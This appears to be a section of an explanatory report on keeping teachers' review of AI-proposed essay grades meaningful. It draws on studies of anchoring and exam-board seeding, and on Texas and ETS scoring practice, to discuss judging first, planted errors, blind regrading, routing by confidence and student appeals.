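*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 150 members of the public read witness statements and rated a defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In one of three cases, a supposed AI system gave the opposite verdict to the one the statements supported. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's verdict, 66% got it right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards. But when the first group then saw the AI's verdict and could confirm or change their own judgement, only 43% chose the right answer. At the same step, 34% of the other group did, and the difference between the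 groups was not statistically significant.

Few people in either group adopted the AI's wrong verdict outright (14% and 20%). By subtraction, more than 40% of each group must have chosen "medium", which looks like a compromise between the statements and the AI. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, also found no lasting benefit from judging first.

Other experiments are more encouraging. Answering first protected Yan's trainee teachers considerably from misleading advice. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment on choosing healthier meals in which people who answered first did better when the AI was wrong. One possible reason for the conflict is that Yan's trainees, unlike teachers choosing a grade, couldn't compromise between their own answer and the AI's, so the less encouraging result may be the better guide for grading.

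In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw the AI's verdicts from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then saw the AI's verdicts and could revise their answers.

| | AI shown from the start | Radiologist judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
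| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Judging first seems to have helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right, though the differences and the groups were small. Anchoring was much weaker for critical findings, where a mistake could endanger the animal. If teachers behave the same way, they may be less anchored by the AI's grade on a final exam than on weekly homework.

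The radiologists who judged first revised only about 5% of the diagnoses on which they disagreed with the AI. After revising, they still disagreed with it on 11% of findings. Each finding was either present or absent, so exactly one side was right in each disagreement. The AI was right on 94% of all findings and these radiologists on 90%, so the AI was right in about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. These radiologists were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

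Judging first can make teachers stubborn. A teacher who has already given an essay a 5 may see the AI's 7 as a challenge to defend against instead of a reason to reread the essay. Fogliato and colleagues cite research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision, and that they regret a reversal more even when it improves the result. The evaluators in Ghana, who also graded first, kept overriding an AI that was probably better than they were. Stubbornness does little harm when the teacher is the better grader.

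Judging first takes little more time than a careful AI-first review, because both require reading the essay. The radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray in either order. In the invented class, reading the essays and the AI's comments takes nine hours. Entering a first grade might add 15 seconds per essay, or half an hour, and settling 20 disagreements at three minutes each would add another hour. The total is ten and a half hours, about half the 20 hours that grading by hand takes. A teacher with only one hour would gain nothing from judging first, and would probably enter hasty grades just to see the AI's.

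*Beyond human subjectivity and error* (2024) proposes a faster version. The teacher enters a score, such as 5 out of 10, and the AI then drafts an explanation of it, which the teacher can use, edit or discard. The teacher still spends less time writing, but the AI no longer provides a check on the score. A model asked to explain a 5 will probably find reasons for a 5, even if the essay deserves a 7. If the AI is also supposed to catch the teacher's mistakes, it should grade the essay before it receives the teacher's score.

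### The AI as second grader

Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person judge first, the AI give a second opinion, and a third party settle any disagreement. ETS, the American non-profit that runs the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, uses a similar system. Its software, e-rater, scores essays using features such as grammar, organisation and word choice. According to the test-preparation company PowerScore, ETS has used e-rater on GRE essays since 2008.

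Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument*, describe the rule that ETS used at the time, known as check scoring:

1. One trained reader and e-rater each score the essay.
2. If the scores are close, the reader's score stands. PowerScore gives the limit as half a point on a scale of 0 to 6.
3. If they are further apart, a second person reads the essay, and the student gets the average of the two human scores.
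4. If the two people differ by more than a point, ETS obtains another human score.

For example, if a reader gives an essay a 4 and e-rater gives it a 4.5, the student gets a 4. If e-rater instead gives it a 3 and a second reader gives it a 5, the student gets a 4.5.

Under this rule, e-rater's number never enters the student's score. When e-rater is wrong, ETS pays for an extra reading. In ordinary AI-assisted grading, a wrong proposal becomes the student's grade unless the teacher notices it. Check scoring doesn't depend on anyone noticing, because subtracting one score from the other reveals the gap.

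ETS tested the rule with a faulty machine by deliberately biasing e-rater (Breyer, Attali and colleagues, 2014, *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*). The need for extra human readings rose by between 5% and 8%. Agreement with all-human scoring also rose, presumably because more essays got a second human reading.

Check scoring can't find a mistake that the reader and the machine share, and it keeps the human score even when the machine's is better. On the KAUST computer vision exam, where the best model graded more consistently than people, check scoring would usually have discarded the more reliable grade. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017), in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, argued for replacing check scoring on the GRE with a combination of human and machine scores. Combining the scores can reduce random error, but it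 also adds the machine's biases to the result.

It is unclear which rule ETS uses now. ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* says that GRE essays still receive an e-rater score but doesn't explain how that score affects the result. PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*, a guide from another test-preparation company, describes a mixture of the two rules. If the reader and e-rater "closely agree", the student gets the average of their scores. Otherwise, a second person reads the essay and only the human scores count. ETS's *Reliability and Standard Error of Measurement* reports that the two ratings of an essay agree about 97% of the time but doesn't specify whether one of them is e-rater's.

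ETS has gone further with the TOEFL, its English test for people who want to study abroad. According to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026), an AI engine scores the speaking and writing sections, and ETS uses human ratings to train the engine and provide oversight. The blog TOEFL Resources quotes an ETS document stating that people review only a sample of the machine's scores, whereas a person and a machine traditionally scored every response. Sabancı University's guide for applicants, *2026 TOEFL iBT*, still describes scoring by both. If the blog is right, most test takers no longer get the independent human reading that made check scoring work.

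The human reading is more valuable now that students can use AI to write. Hao (2026) reports in *AI-assisted Writing*, an article for ETS, that e-rater gave AI-generated essays higher scores than human raters did, because it gave credit for polished language even where the reasoning was thin. Under check scoring, a large gap between the human and machine scores would send the essay to a second reader, but if the machine scored alone, there would be no human score to compare with its own.

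A school could use the same method with a colleague as the second reader. Suppose the teacher in the invented class also gets 12 of the 120 grades wrong, independently of the AI's 12. On average, only about one essay would have two wrong grades, and about 22 would have one. A colleague could read those 22 in an hour and a half. But a two-point rule would miss some of them, such as when the teacher gives a 7 and the AI a 6 to an essay that deserves a 5. The colleague would also get some essays on which both grades were acceptable. Real mistakes probably overlap more than this, since confident prose can lead both a teacher and a model to grade too high.

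The colleague shouldn't see either grade before reading the work, and the AI shouldn't see the teacher's grade. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that language models are susceptible to anchoring too. A model scored a piece of work from 0 to 5, sometimes after being shown a random score that it had reason to think came from an earlier judge. The random score influenced the model's own score. The model was also given an attempt number with the random score, so the score alone may not explain the whole effect. A school can easily avoid the problem by leaving the teacher's grade out of the prompt.

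### Empty boxes, highlighted passages and required reasons

If the AI's grade is already in the grade box, a teacher who does nothing approves it, whereas an empty box requires the teacher to type a number. FeedbackWriter left the comment box empty, and assistants didn't use most of the AI's drafts. But a teacher can still copy a grade displayed elsewhere on the screen. The Greek teachers all entered their own grades, and the wrong 5 still seems to have shifted many of those grades towards it. An empty box helps prevent absent-minded approval, but there is little reason to think it reduces anchoring.

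A bolder option is to hide the AI's grade and show only the passages that bear on each criterion. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research in which explanations made people trust right and wrong suggestions alike, while sources helped them accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. These passages are more like sources than explanations, because the teacher can read and judge them directly. Hiding the grade also prevents the teacher from anchoring on it.

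The risk is that the teacher reads only what the software highlights. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study of 50 professionals who interpreted mammograms with and without computer-aided detection, which points out suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the software. A good teacher might similarly miss a subtle argument in an unhighlighted paragraph, so this design probably works best if the highlights appear after the teacher has read everything once.

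Asking teachers for a reason before they approve a grade is meant to keep them from clicking through automatically. Psychologists call this kind of interruption cognitive forcing. Fogliato and colleagues cite studies of two other interruptions, in which people had to request the AI's advice or wait for it to load. Both reduced reliance on the AI and improved performance, but took more time. The evidence for requiring written reasons in grading is only indirect. Teachers who can write anything will soon paste in the AI's reason, so the form should require a line from the essay, which they must at least open to find. Writing 120 reasons at 30 seconds each would take an hour.

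A school could save time by requiring reasons only for some grades. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, an online training module based on the experiment in Greece, advises people to ask the AI for the exact text behind any negative verdict and check the quotation against the original, though it acknowledges that this is not a proven remedy. Checking only negative verdicts could also direct attention away from grades that are too generous, and the Greek teachers ended up even further from the fair grade on those.

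### Showing the AI's reasons and confidence

Many grading tools show reasons for each proposed grade, but reasons alone may not keep teachers from accepting wrong grades. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations alone did not reduce over-reliance, meaning the acceptance of wrong AI output. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that language models can give unfaithful explanations, which don't reflect how the model reached its answer. For example, a model might lower a grade because of a student's informal style but give "insufficient evidence" as the reason. The teacher would probably find that reason convincing, since most essays could use more evidence.

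The AI's reasons help teachers catch errors when they contradict the grade, as in the KAUST case where the model listed credit for a student's answer but gave it 0. Without such a contradiction, reasons seem more likely to make teachers trust the grade than to help them catch an error.

Confidence figures have slightly better support. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites a study in which people were less likely to follow wrong answers that included a phrase like "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depended on the wording. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, the five experienced teachers rated the confidence figures 4.8 out of 5 for helpfulness, higher than the AI's scores or its reasons. The system calculated confidence from the probabilities it gave each possible score, and low figures did identify hard essays. On those, the AI's agreement with the reference scores was only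 0.55, while the experienced teachers reached 0.68. But the study did not test whether the figures helped anyone catch a wrong score.

The experiment with radiologists suggests that how the software displays its confidence matters as much as the confidence figure itself. The software showed a figure for every finding and added a red triangle when it reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it. The difference in the AI's confidence was trivial, so the triangle probably caused most of the jump. Among radiologists who made their own judgment before seeing the output, the jump was smaller, from 25% to 40%.

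Grading software that puts a "check this" label on every grade below 60% confidence could have a similar effect. Teachers might study a grade at 59% and approve one at 61% with little scrutiny. They would also have less reason to question the AI's confident mistakes than if the software showed no confidence figure.

### Training and warnings

Schools can also teach reviewers how AI works and where it fails. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short lesson of this kind on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. About half read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. The rest read only a general introduction. All then solved eight maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, four of which were wrong.

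| | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 49% | 56% |
| Right suggestions rejected | 37% | 19% |

Only the second difference was statistically significant. The text seems to have made students more suspicious without making them much better at telling what was correct from what was not. If it had effects of the same size on teachers in the invented class, they would catch about one more of the 12 wrong grades and reject about 19 more of the 108 acceptable ones.

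This is a preprint, and the full text took only about three and a half minutes longer to read. Puppart and Aru tested so few students that they could easily have missed a real drop in over-reliance. They cite earlier experiments with better results. In one, a short warning that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. In another, a five-minute text reduced both kinds of error.

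A longer lesson with practice may work better. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop in a French school, where pupils discussed faulty AI answers and practised improving prompts. Two days later, 116 pupils, some of whom had not attended, solved science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out important information. Pupils from the workshop accepted 52% of the poor prompts, while the others accepted 67%. After using a poor prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

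The workshop pupils accepted good prompts nearly as often as the others did, so they may have become more discerning rather than just more suspicious. However, the school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who attended it missed the test. The groups may therefore have differed for other reasons, and a test after two days can't show whether the effect lasts.

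General warnings seem less effective. Requarth describes a study in which people wrote essays on social issues with biased autocomplete suggestions, and their opinions shifted towards the AI's. Warning them beforehand didn't prevent this, and explaining the bias afterwards didn't undo it. In another study he cites, people who knew more about AI were more confident about their answers to law school admission questions but less accurate in judging how well they had done. Teachers who feel immune to the AI's influence after training may be no better at resisting it.

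Warning teachers about the particular mistakes their tool makes is probably more useful than telling them that AI can make mistakes, which gives them no reason to question one grade more than another. A teacher who is told, for example, that the tool takes about a point off essays in informal English knows which essays to reread and what to look for.

These studies of training and warnings mostly tested students and the general public, so teachers might respond differently. In the Taiwanese study of video scoring, the raters were warned to verify the AI's scores and still missed more than half of the planted errors. Every rater got the warning, so nobody knows how many they would have caught without it.

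## Testing the review and choosing which work gets full attention

A school can find out how many wrong grades its teachers catch by making some of the AI's proposed grades wrong on purpose. It can't get this number from its logs, because they don't show which proposals were wrong. Even a school that trains its teachers, or hides the AI's grade until they have entered their own, may still not know how many wrong grades they catch.

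### Planting wrong proposals

Before the review starts, two experienced graders agree on a fair grade for each of a few essays. The software then shows the reviewing teacher a wrong grade for each of these, such as a 7 for an essay that deserves a 5, with a comment justifying the 7. The teacher works through the whole queue as usual. Afterwards the school counts how many of the wrong grades the teacher corrected, gives all the test essays their agreed grades, and only then releases the results. The school can't run this test safely with a tool that returns grades to students straight away.

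The school should decide beforehand what counts as a correction, for example whether it is enough to change the planted 7 to a 6.

Suppose a teacher corrects 3 of 10 planted errors. The detection rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 11% to 60%, so the teacher may be missing nearly all errors or catching more than half. If the teacher corrected 30 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 22% to 40%, only about a third as wide.

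A class of 120 is too small for 100 planted errors, but a department can pool its classes. Planting six errors in each of 17 classes gives 102. The pooled catch rate describes the department, not any one teacher. A rate of 30% could come from a few teachers who catch nearly everything and many who catch nothing. In that case the interval is also too narrow, because it treats the 102 results as independent.

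A detection rate can also make a teacher who changes grades at random, as Joan did, look more careful than she is. The school should therefore also record how often the teacher changes correct proposals, again using essays whose fair grade the two graders have agreed on. A teacher who changes 30% of the wrong proposals and 28% of the right ones is hardly responding to the essays.

The result depends on which errors the school plants. The Taiwanese raters caught four-point errors almost twice as often as two-point ones, so a test made up of glaring mistakes will make the review look better than it is. The best errors to plant are probably ones the tool has made in earlier classes. Planting also makes errors more common than usual. The better model in the earlier example made 3.6 errors per class, and six planted ones would bring the total to nearly ten. If teachers catch a larger share of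 errors when errors are common, the test will overstate the share they catch in an ordinary week.

### How exam boards test their markers

Exam boards in England already run hidden tests on examiners as they mark real exams. Ofqual's *Exam marking* (2018) describes the method, which the boards call seeding. Before marking begins, senior examiners choose some students' answers and agree on a "definitive" mark for each. The system then mixes these answers into the on-screen queues of examiners, who mark them without knowing which ones are seeds.

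Each seed has a tolerance. A one-mark question would probably have none, because the answer either earns the mark or doesn't. An eight-mark question might have a tolerance of one mark either way, so if the definitive mark is 6, the examiner passes with a 5, 6 or 7. An examiner who falls outside the tolerance must stop marking that question until a team leader has reviewed their marking and given feedback, but can carry on with other questions. An examiner who fails repeatedly may be barred from marking that question permanently.

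Seeds typically make up about 5% of an examiner's work, according to *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016). In the invented class, that would be six essays. The student always gets the definitive mark on a seed, not the examiner's. At one exam board, WJEC, examiners mark eight seeds for each question and have to stop if they get too many wrong, according to its *Marking of examination scripts*.

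According to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), the board may also check and correct the examiner's earlier marking. A school that copied only the test and the retraining would leave out this step, which is the part that helps students. If a teacher approves four of six planted errors, someone should recheck the other grades that teacher approved.

Examiners do well on seeds when the questions are short. In Rhead and colleagues' figures for physics in 2015, about 95% of the roughly 2.2 million marks given to seeds matched the definitive mark exactly. Most of those questions were worth six marks or fewer, and exact agreement was lower on questions worth more. A school that tests reviewers on essays needs a wider tolerance, or it will fail careful teachers over ordinary differences of opinion.

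These results don't predict how many wrong AI grades a teacher would catch, because an examiner marks a seed without seeing anyone else's mark. AI-first review is closer to the older procedure for paper scripts, in which a team leader checks marks an examiner has already written down. Ofqual acknowledges that team leaders who can see the examiner's mark are more likely to agree with it, and considers the more objective comparison an advantage of on-screen marking.

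### Deception, trust and learning to spot the plants

A school that plants errors can be open with its teachers about it. It can tell them roughly how many errors it plants, who sees the results and what happens after a poor one, and keep secret only where the errors are. This addresses the obvious objection that the school is deceiving its own staff. Examiners, most of whom are experienced teachers, accept something similar. They know that seeds exist but not which answers are seeds.

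Teachers who know about the planted errors will probably check more carefully. This is welcome if the school keeps planting them, but a test that runs for only a fortnight would overstate how carefully teachers usually check.

Trust depends a good deal on what the school does with the results. With six planted errors per class, one teacher's result is far too imprecise to justify discipline, which would be unfair and unpopular. A low rate across a department more likely points to too little time or a badly designed screen. The school could still act on an individual result by offering help or checking more of that teacher's grades, since neither does much harm if the result was bad luck.

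Markers can also learn to recognise seeds. Rhead and colleagues note that examiners sometimes receive feedback that includes the definitive mark for a seed, and may remember it if they see the same seed again. Some examiners may also meet seeds whose marks they helped to set. In schools, teachers know their students, so an essay borrowed from another year would stand out in a class of 30. That is a good reason to plant wrong proposals on the class's own essays. The comment also has to fit the wrong grade, because a teacher could notice that a 4 out of 10 doesn't match a paragraph of praise without reading the essay.

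The agreed grade may be wrong. Rhead and colleagues suggest that when most examiners give a seed the same mark and it differs from the definitive mark, the definitive mark may be wrong. So when nearly every teacher in a department "misses" the same planted error, the school should reread the essay before drawing conclusions about the teachers.

### Regrading a random sample blind

Planted errors test how teachers handle mistakes that someone else chose, so they don't show how many real mistakes are left after the review, or whether those mistakes tend to make grades too high or too low. To find that out, the school can pick essays at random and have a colleague grade them without seeing the AI's proposal or the teacher's final grade.

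Some exam boards have a second examiner mark a sample of long answers without knowing the first mark. In the version Ofqual describes, a third examiner settles any difference larger than the tolerance. Rhead and colleagues found that some boards award the higher of the two marks if they are close enough, while others always use the senior examiner's. A school also has to choose which grade to award. If it gives sampled students the higher one, only students picked at random get a second chance at a better grade.

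Unlike an edit rate, a blind sample shows how far the final grades are from an independent judgement, and in which direction. Suppose a colleague regrades 30 of the 120 essays, which takes two hours at four minutes each. If the gaps between the colleague's grades and the final grades have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the average gap is accurate to within about 0.4 points, enough to detect that the class's grades are a point too low on average.

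A random sample of 30 essays is too small to reveal an unfair pattern within the class. If 30 of the 120 students write in a non-native style, the sample will include only seven or eight of their essays. The estimated difference between the two groups would then be uncertain by about one point either way, which could hide a one-point penalty. If the colleague regraded all 30 essays written in a non-native style and 30 others, the uncertainty would fall to about 0.6 points. A school that suspects a particular bias should therefore deliberately sample more essays from the students it would affect, or combine several classes.

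Such checks become routine when there is enough work to sample. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports on the state's school reading and writing tests, in which software scores most written answers and people independently score a random tenth. That sample contained more than 900,000 answers. The agency compared the software's scores with the human scores separately for girls, boys, Black, Latino and White students, poorer students and English learners. Nearly every question met the agency's targets for agreement and average scores in every group, but one two-point question fell short for boys and for English learners.

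The regrading should check how the AI ranks the students as well as how high or low it grades them. In the mathematics exam that Sapkota and Murshed studied, switching Gemini 3.1 Pro from strict to lenient instructions cut its average error on exam totals from 12.7 points to 8.0, but the correlation between its totals and the human graders' totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34. An instructor who looked only at the average error would have chosen the lenient instructions, even though they produced a ranking less like the human graders' ranking.

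A gap between two grades doesn't show which one is wrong. When Texas school districts sued over computer scoring, the judge wrote that having people rescore tests showed whether the software and a human agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'" (The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025)). A school can address this by getting a third opinion on essays where the two grades are two or more points apart.

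A single class is also too small to count rare errors. If six wrong grades remain among the 120 after review, a sample of 30 has about a 17% chance of containing none of them. Planted errors are much more efficient for that purpose because each one tests the reviewer.

### Sending uncertain work to people

Few teachers have nine hours for every set of essays. One answer, called routing, is for a person to fully grade the essays the AI graded with low confidence and lightly review the rest.

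Texas selects answers for human scoring on a very large scale. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how software, which is not a large language model, scores every answer written in English. At least a quarter of those answers then go to trained people, whose score replaces the software's. The answers sent to people include a random sample, unusual answers (such as those with words new to the software), and answers the software scores with low confidence, which the agency says often lie on the border between two scores.

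The confidence figure comes from a separate statistical model, which uses patterns in the software's output to predict whether its score will match a human's final score. Answers in the bottom tenth for confidence go to a person, who doesn't see the software's score. In spring 2024 the state scored 9.7 million answers, and 28.2% went to people. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Texas had hired about 6,000 temporary scorers the year before and now needed fewer than 2,000.

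The software's confidence figure predicts disagreement with human scores. On short answers, the software matched the human score exactly 87.1% of the time in the random sample, but only 72.5% when its confidence was low. Some of the low-confidence answers were hard, since two people also agreed less often on them (78.9% compared with 84.8%).

Even so, most of the disagreements were on answers that the software was confident about. The agency's figures imply roughly the following for every 100 short answers:

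| | Low confidence | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 18 | 82 |
| Software and human disagree | 5 | 8 |
| Disagreement rate | 27.5% | about 10% |

(The low-confidence share is above a tenth because the state retrained the software partway through and counted answers that either version was unsure about.)

Low-confidence answers were nearly three times as likely as the rest to have a disputed score, but about six in ten disputed scores were on answers not marked low-confidence. Sending people only the low-confidence answers would have left those scores unchanged. Texas knows about them only because it also sends people a random sample, and a school that routes work by confidence needs a random sample for the same reason.

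If the tool in the invented class behaved like this, it would flag about 22 of the 120 essays, including four or five of the 12 with wrong grades. Grading those 22 by hand at ten minutes each and spending thirty seconds on each of the other 98 would take four and a half hours, half the time of reading everything. If the teacher graded the flagged essays perfectly but caught nothing in the quick checks, seven or eight wrong grades would remain. A teacher who read every essay and caught half of the errors would leave six. Routing is therefore a reasonable use of limited time, but most students would get no real review. A university that has promised every student a real review can't keep that promise this way, and spot checks are not an acceptable substitute under the ICO's draft guidance.

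Evidence on large language models is thinner. In the study of essays by Chinese high-school students, low confidence picked out the essays that the AI scored inaccurately. But by Pensieve's estimate, about 5% of its confident results were wrong. A tool could also predict which comments a teacher will edit, as researchers did with Tutoria, but that would send teachers the drafts they already tend to correct, and the errors they overlook would remain.

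Li, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop*, use confidence to decide which questions about the rubric to send to a human expert. The language model writes questions about parts it finds unclear, and the expert answers those that arise from the model's least confident grades. The system then uses the answers to revise the rubric. They report more accurate grading than earlier methods on six test questions for mathematics teachers, though another language model answered some of the rubric questions in place of the expert. Clarifying the rubric this way may help more students than regrading a single essay, because one answer can improve the grades of a whole class.

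Borderline grades are the other natural candidates for routing to a person, but the rule works only if the AI is fairly accurate. In the OpRaise study, the AI's marks differed from the official marks by at least five on average. An error of five can move any mark in a ten-mark degree band across a boundary, turning a 64 into a 59 or a 65 into a 70. A university that sent a person every essay whose band could change through such an error would therefore send them all. If the typical error were two marks, it would send about four in ten.

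Routing can also waste people's time. Expert scorers in Texas gave a zero to at least 97% of the answers that the software had flagged for unfamiliar vocabulary, and the agency is considering whether to stop sending them to people. The agency could discover this because it had kept both scores.

### What student appeals catch

Students can also check grades, and they know their own essays better than any reviewer. In *Gender Biased Resistance to Harsh Feedback*, Saygin, Pollard and colleagues (2025) studied which students complain about their grades. Their data cover 8,498 short essays from introductory economics courses at a large American university, where essays were randomly assigned to human graders. After each semester, two more people graded every essay without seeing the first score, and the researchers used the average of the three scores as the fair grade.

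Students contested 439 of the grades, or about 5%. Most complaints were about essays that the grader had marked below the fair grade, and each extra point of harshness on the economics content raised the chance of a complaint by about 1.4 percentage points. This is good evidence that appeals help identify grading errors. Complaints were also more common when the two later graders disagreed, and a second opinion is least likely to settle the grade for those essays.

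But the complaints also depended on the grader's name. The researchers showed each student a name picked at random, and students were about 20% more likely to contest a grade under a name like Emma or Jessica than under one like Eric or James. Saygin and colleagues also cite research that found male students ask for regrades more often than female students and are more likely to get a better grade. Their own study didn't include grades that students believed came from an AI. Swanson's impression that his students challenge the software more readily than they challenge him suggests that an AI label would matter, though it is hard to say how much.

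Fees can also discourage families from requesting a rescore. Texas charges $50 for rescoring a test if the score stays the same. The principal of a high school where most students come from low-income families told The Dallas Morning News that parents there were unlikely to take that risk. The district took the risk instead and sent in 59 of the school's tests. Scores rose on 22, and seven students went from failing to passing.

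Appeals rarely catch a grade that is too high, because the student who received it has no reason to complain. Some systems, such as Texas's, don't allow a rescored test to go down, so appeals there can correct only scores that are too low. Suppose six of the 12 wrong grades in the invented class are too low and six are too high, and the teacher misses them all. If three of the students with grades that are too low appeal and win, nine wrong grades remain. Six of those are too high, so the class's grades are now too high on average.

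Appeals also don't show how often the grading is wrong. By the end of July 2025, Texas had received about 21,600 rescoring requests out of more than 3 million reading tests, and 28% of the scores in those requests had changed. The true error rate could be far below 28%, because districts choose tests whose scores they expect to rise. It could also be far above 0.2%, the share of all tests whose scores changed, because so few were submitted for rescoring. Appeals are more useful for identifying problems to investigate. In Dallas, scores rose on 85% of the roughly 450 third-grade tests submitted, compared with 35% of the district's requests overall. A blind sample of third-grade tests would show whether the problem extended beyond those the district had chosen.

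A teacher who regrades a contested essay shouldn't see the disputed grade before regrading it. Mixing in a few uncontested essays would help keep the teacher from knowing which student complained.

### What the institution has to supply

These checks take time, mostly from colleagues of the teacher being tested. For the invented class, two graders would need a total of about 48 minutes to agree on fair grades for six planted errors, and the blind regrading of 30 essays would take two hours. Added to the nine hours of review, that makes nearly 12 hours, which is still eight fewer than grading by hand. A department could greatly reduce the time for checks by testing only a few classes each term. If it has allowed only one hour for the whole review, it can conclude without planting errors that nobody is reading the essays.

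Teachers also need the authority to act on what they find. Changing a grade shouldn't require a longer justification than approving one. Teachers should also be able to stop the tool as well as overrule it. Exam boards take an examiner off one question and let them continue with the others. Similarly, if the software misreads question 3, a department could grade that question by hand until someone has corrected the instructions.

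Finally, the institution has to record details that most of the logs described earlier lack. For each essay, it needs the proposed grade, the final grade, whether the teacher saw the proposal before judging, and how long the teacher spent. It also needs the model version and the exact instructions the model was given, because a change to either can shift the grades of a whole class. Without these records, a university that discovers in March that its tool has been taking a point off for informal writing can't tell which of the autumn's essays to regrade.
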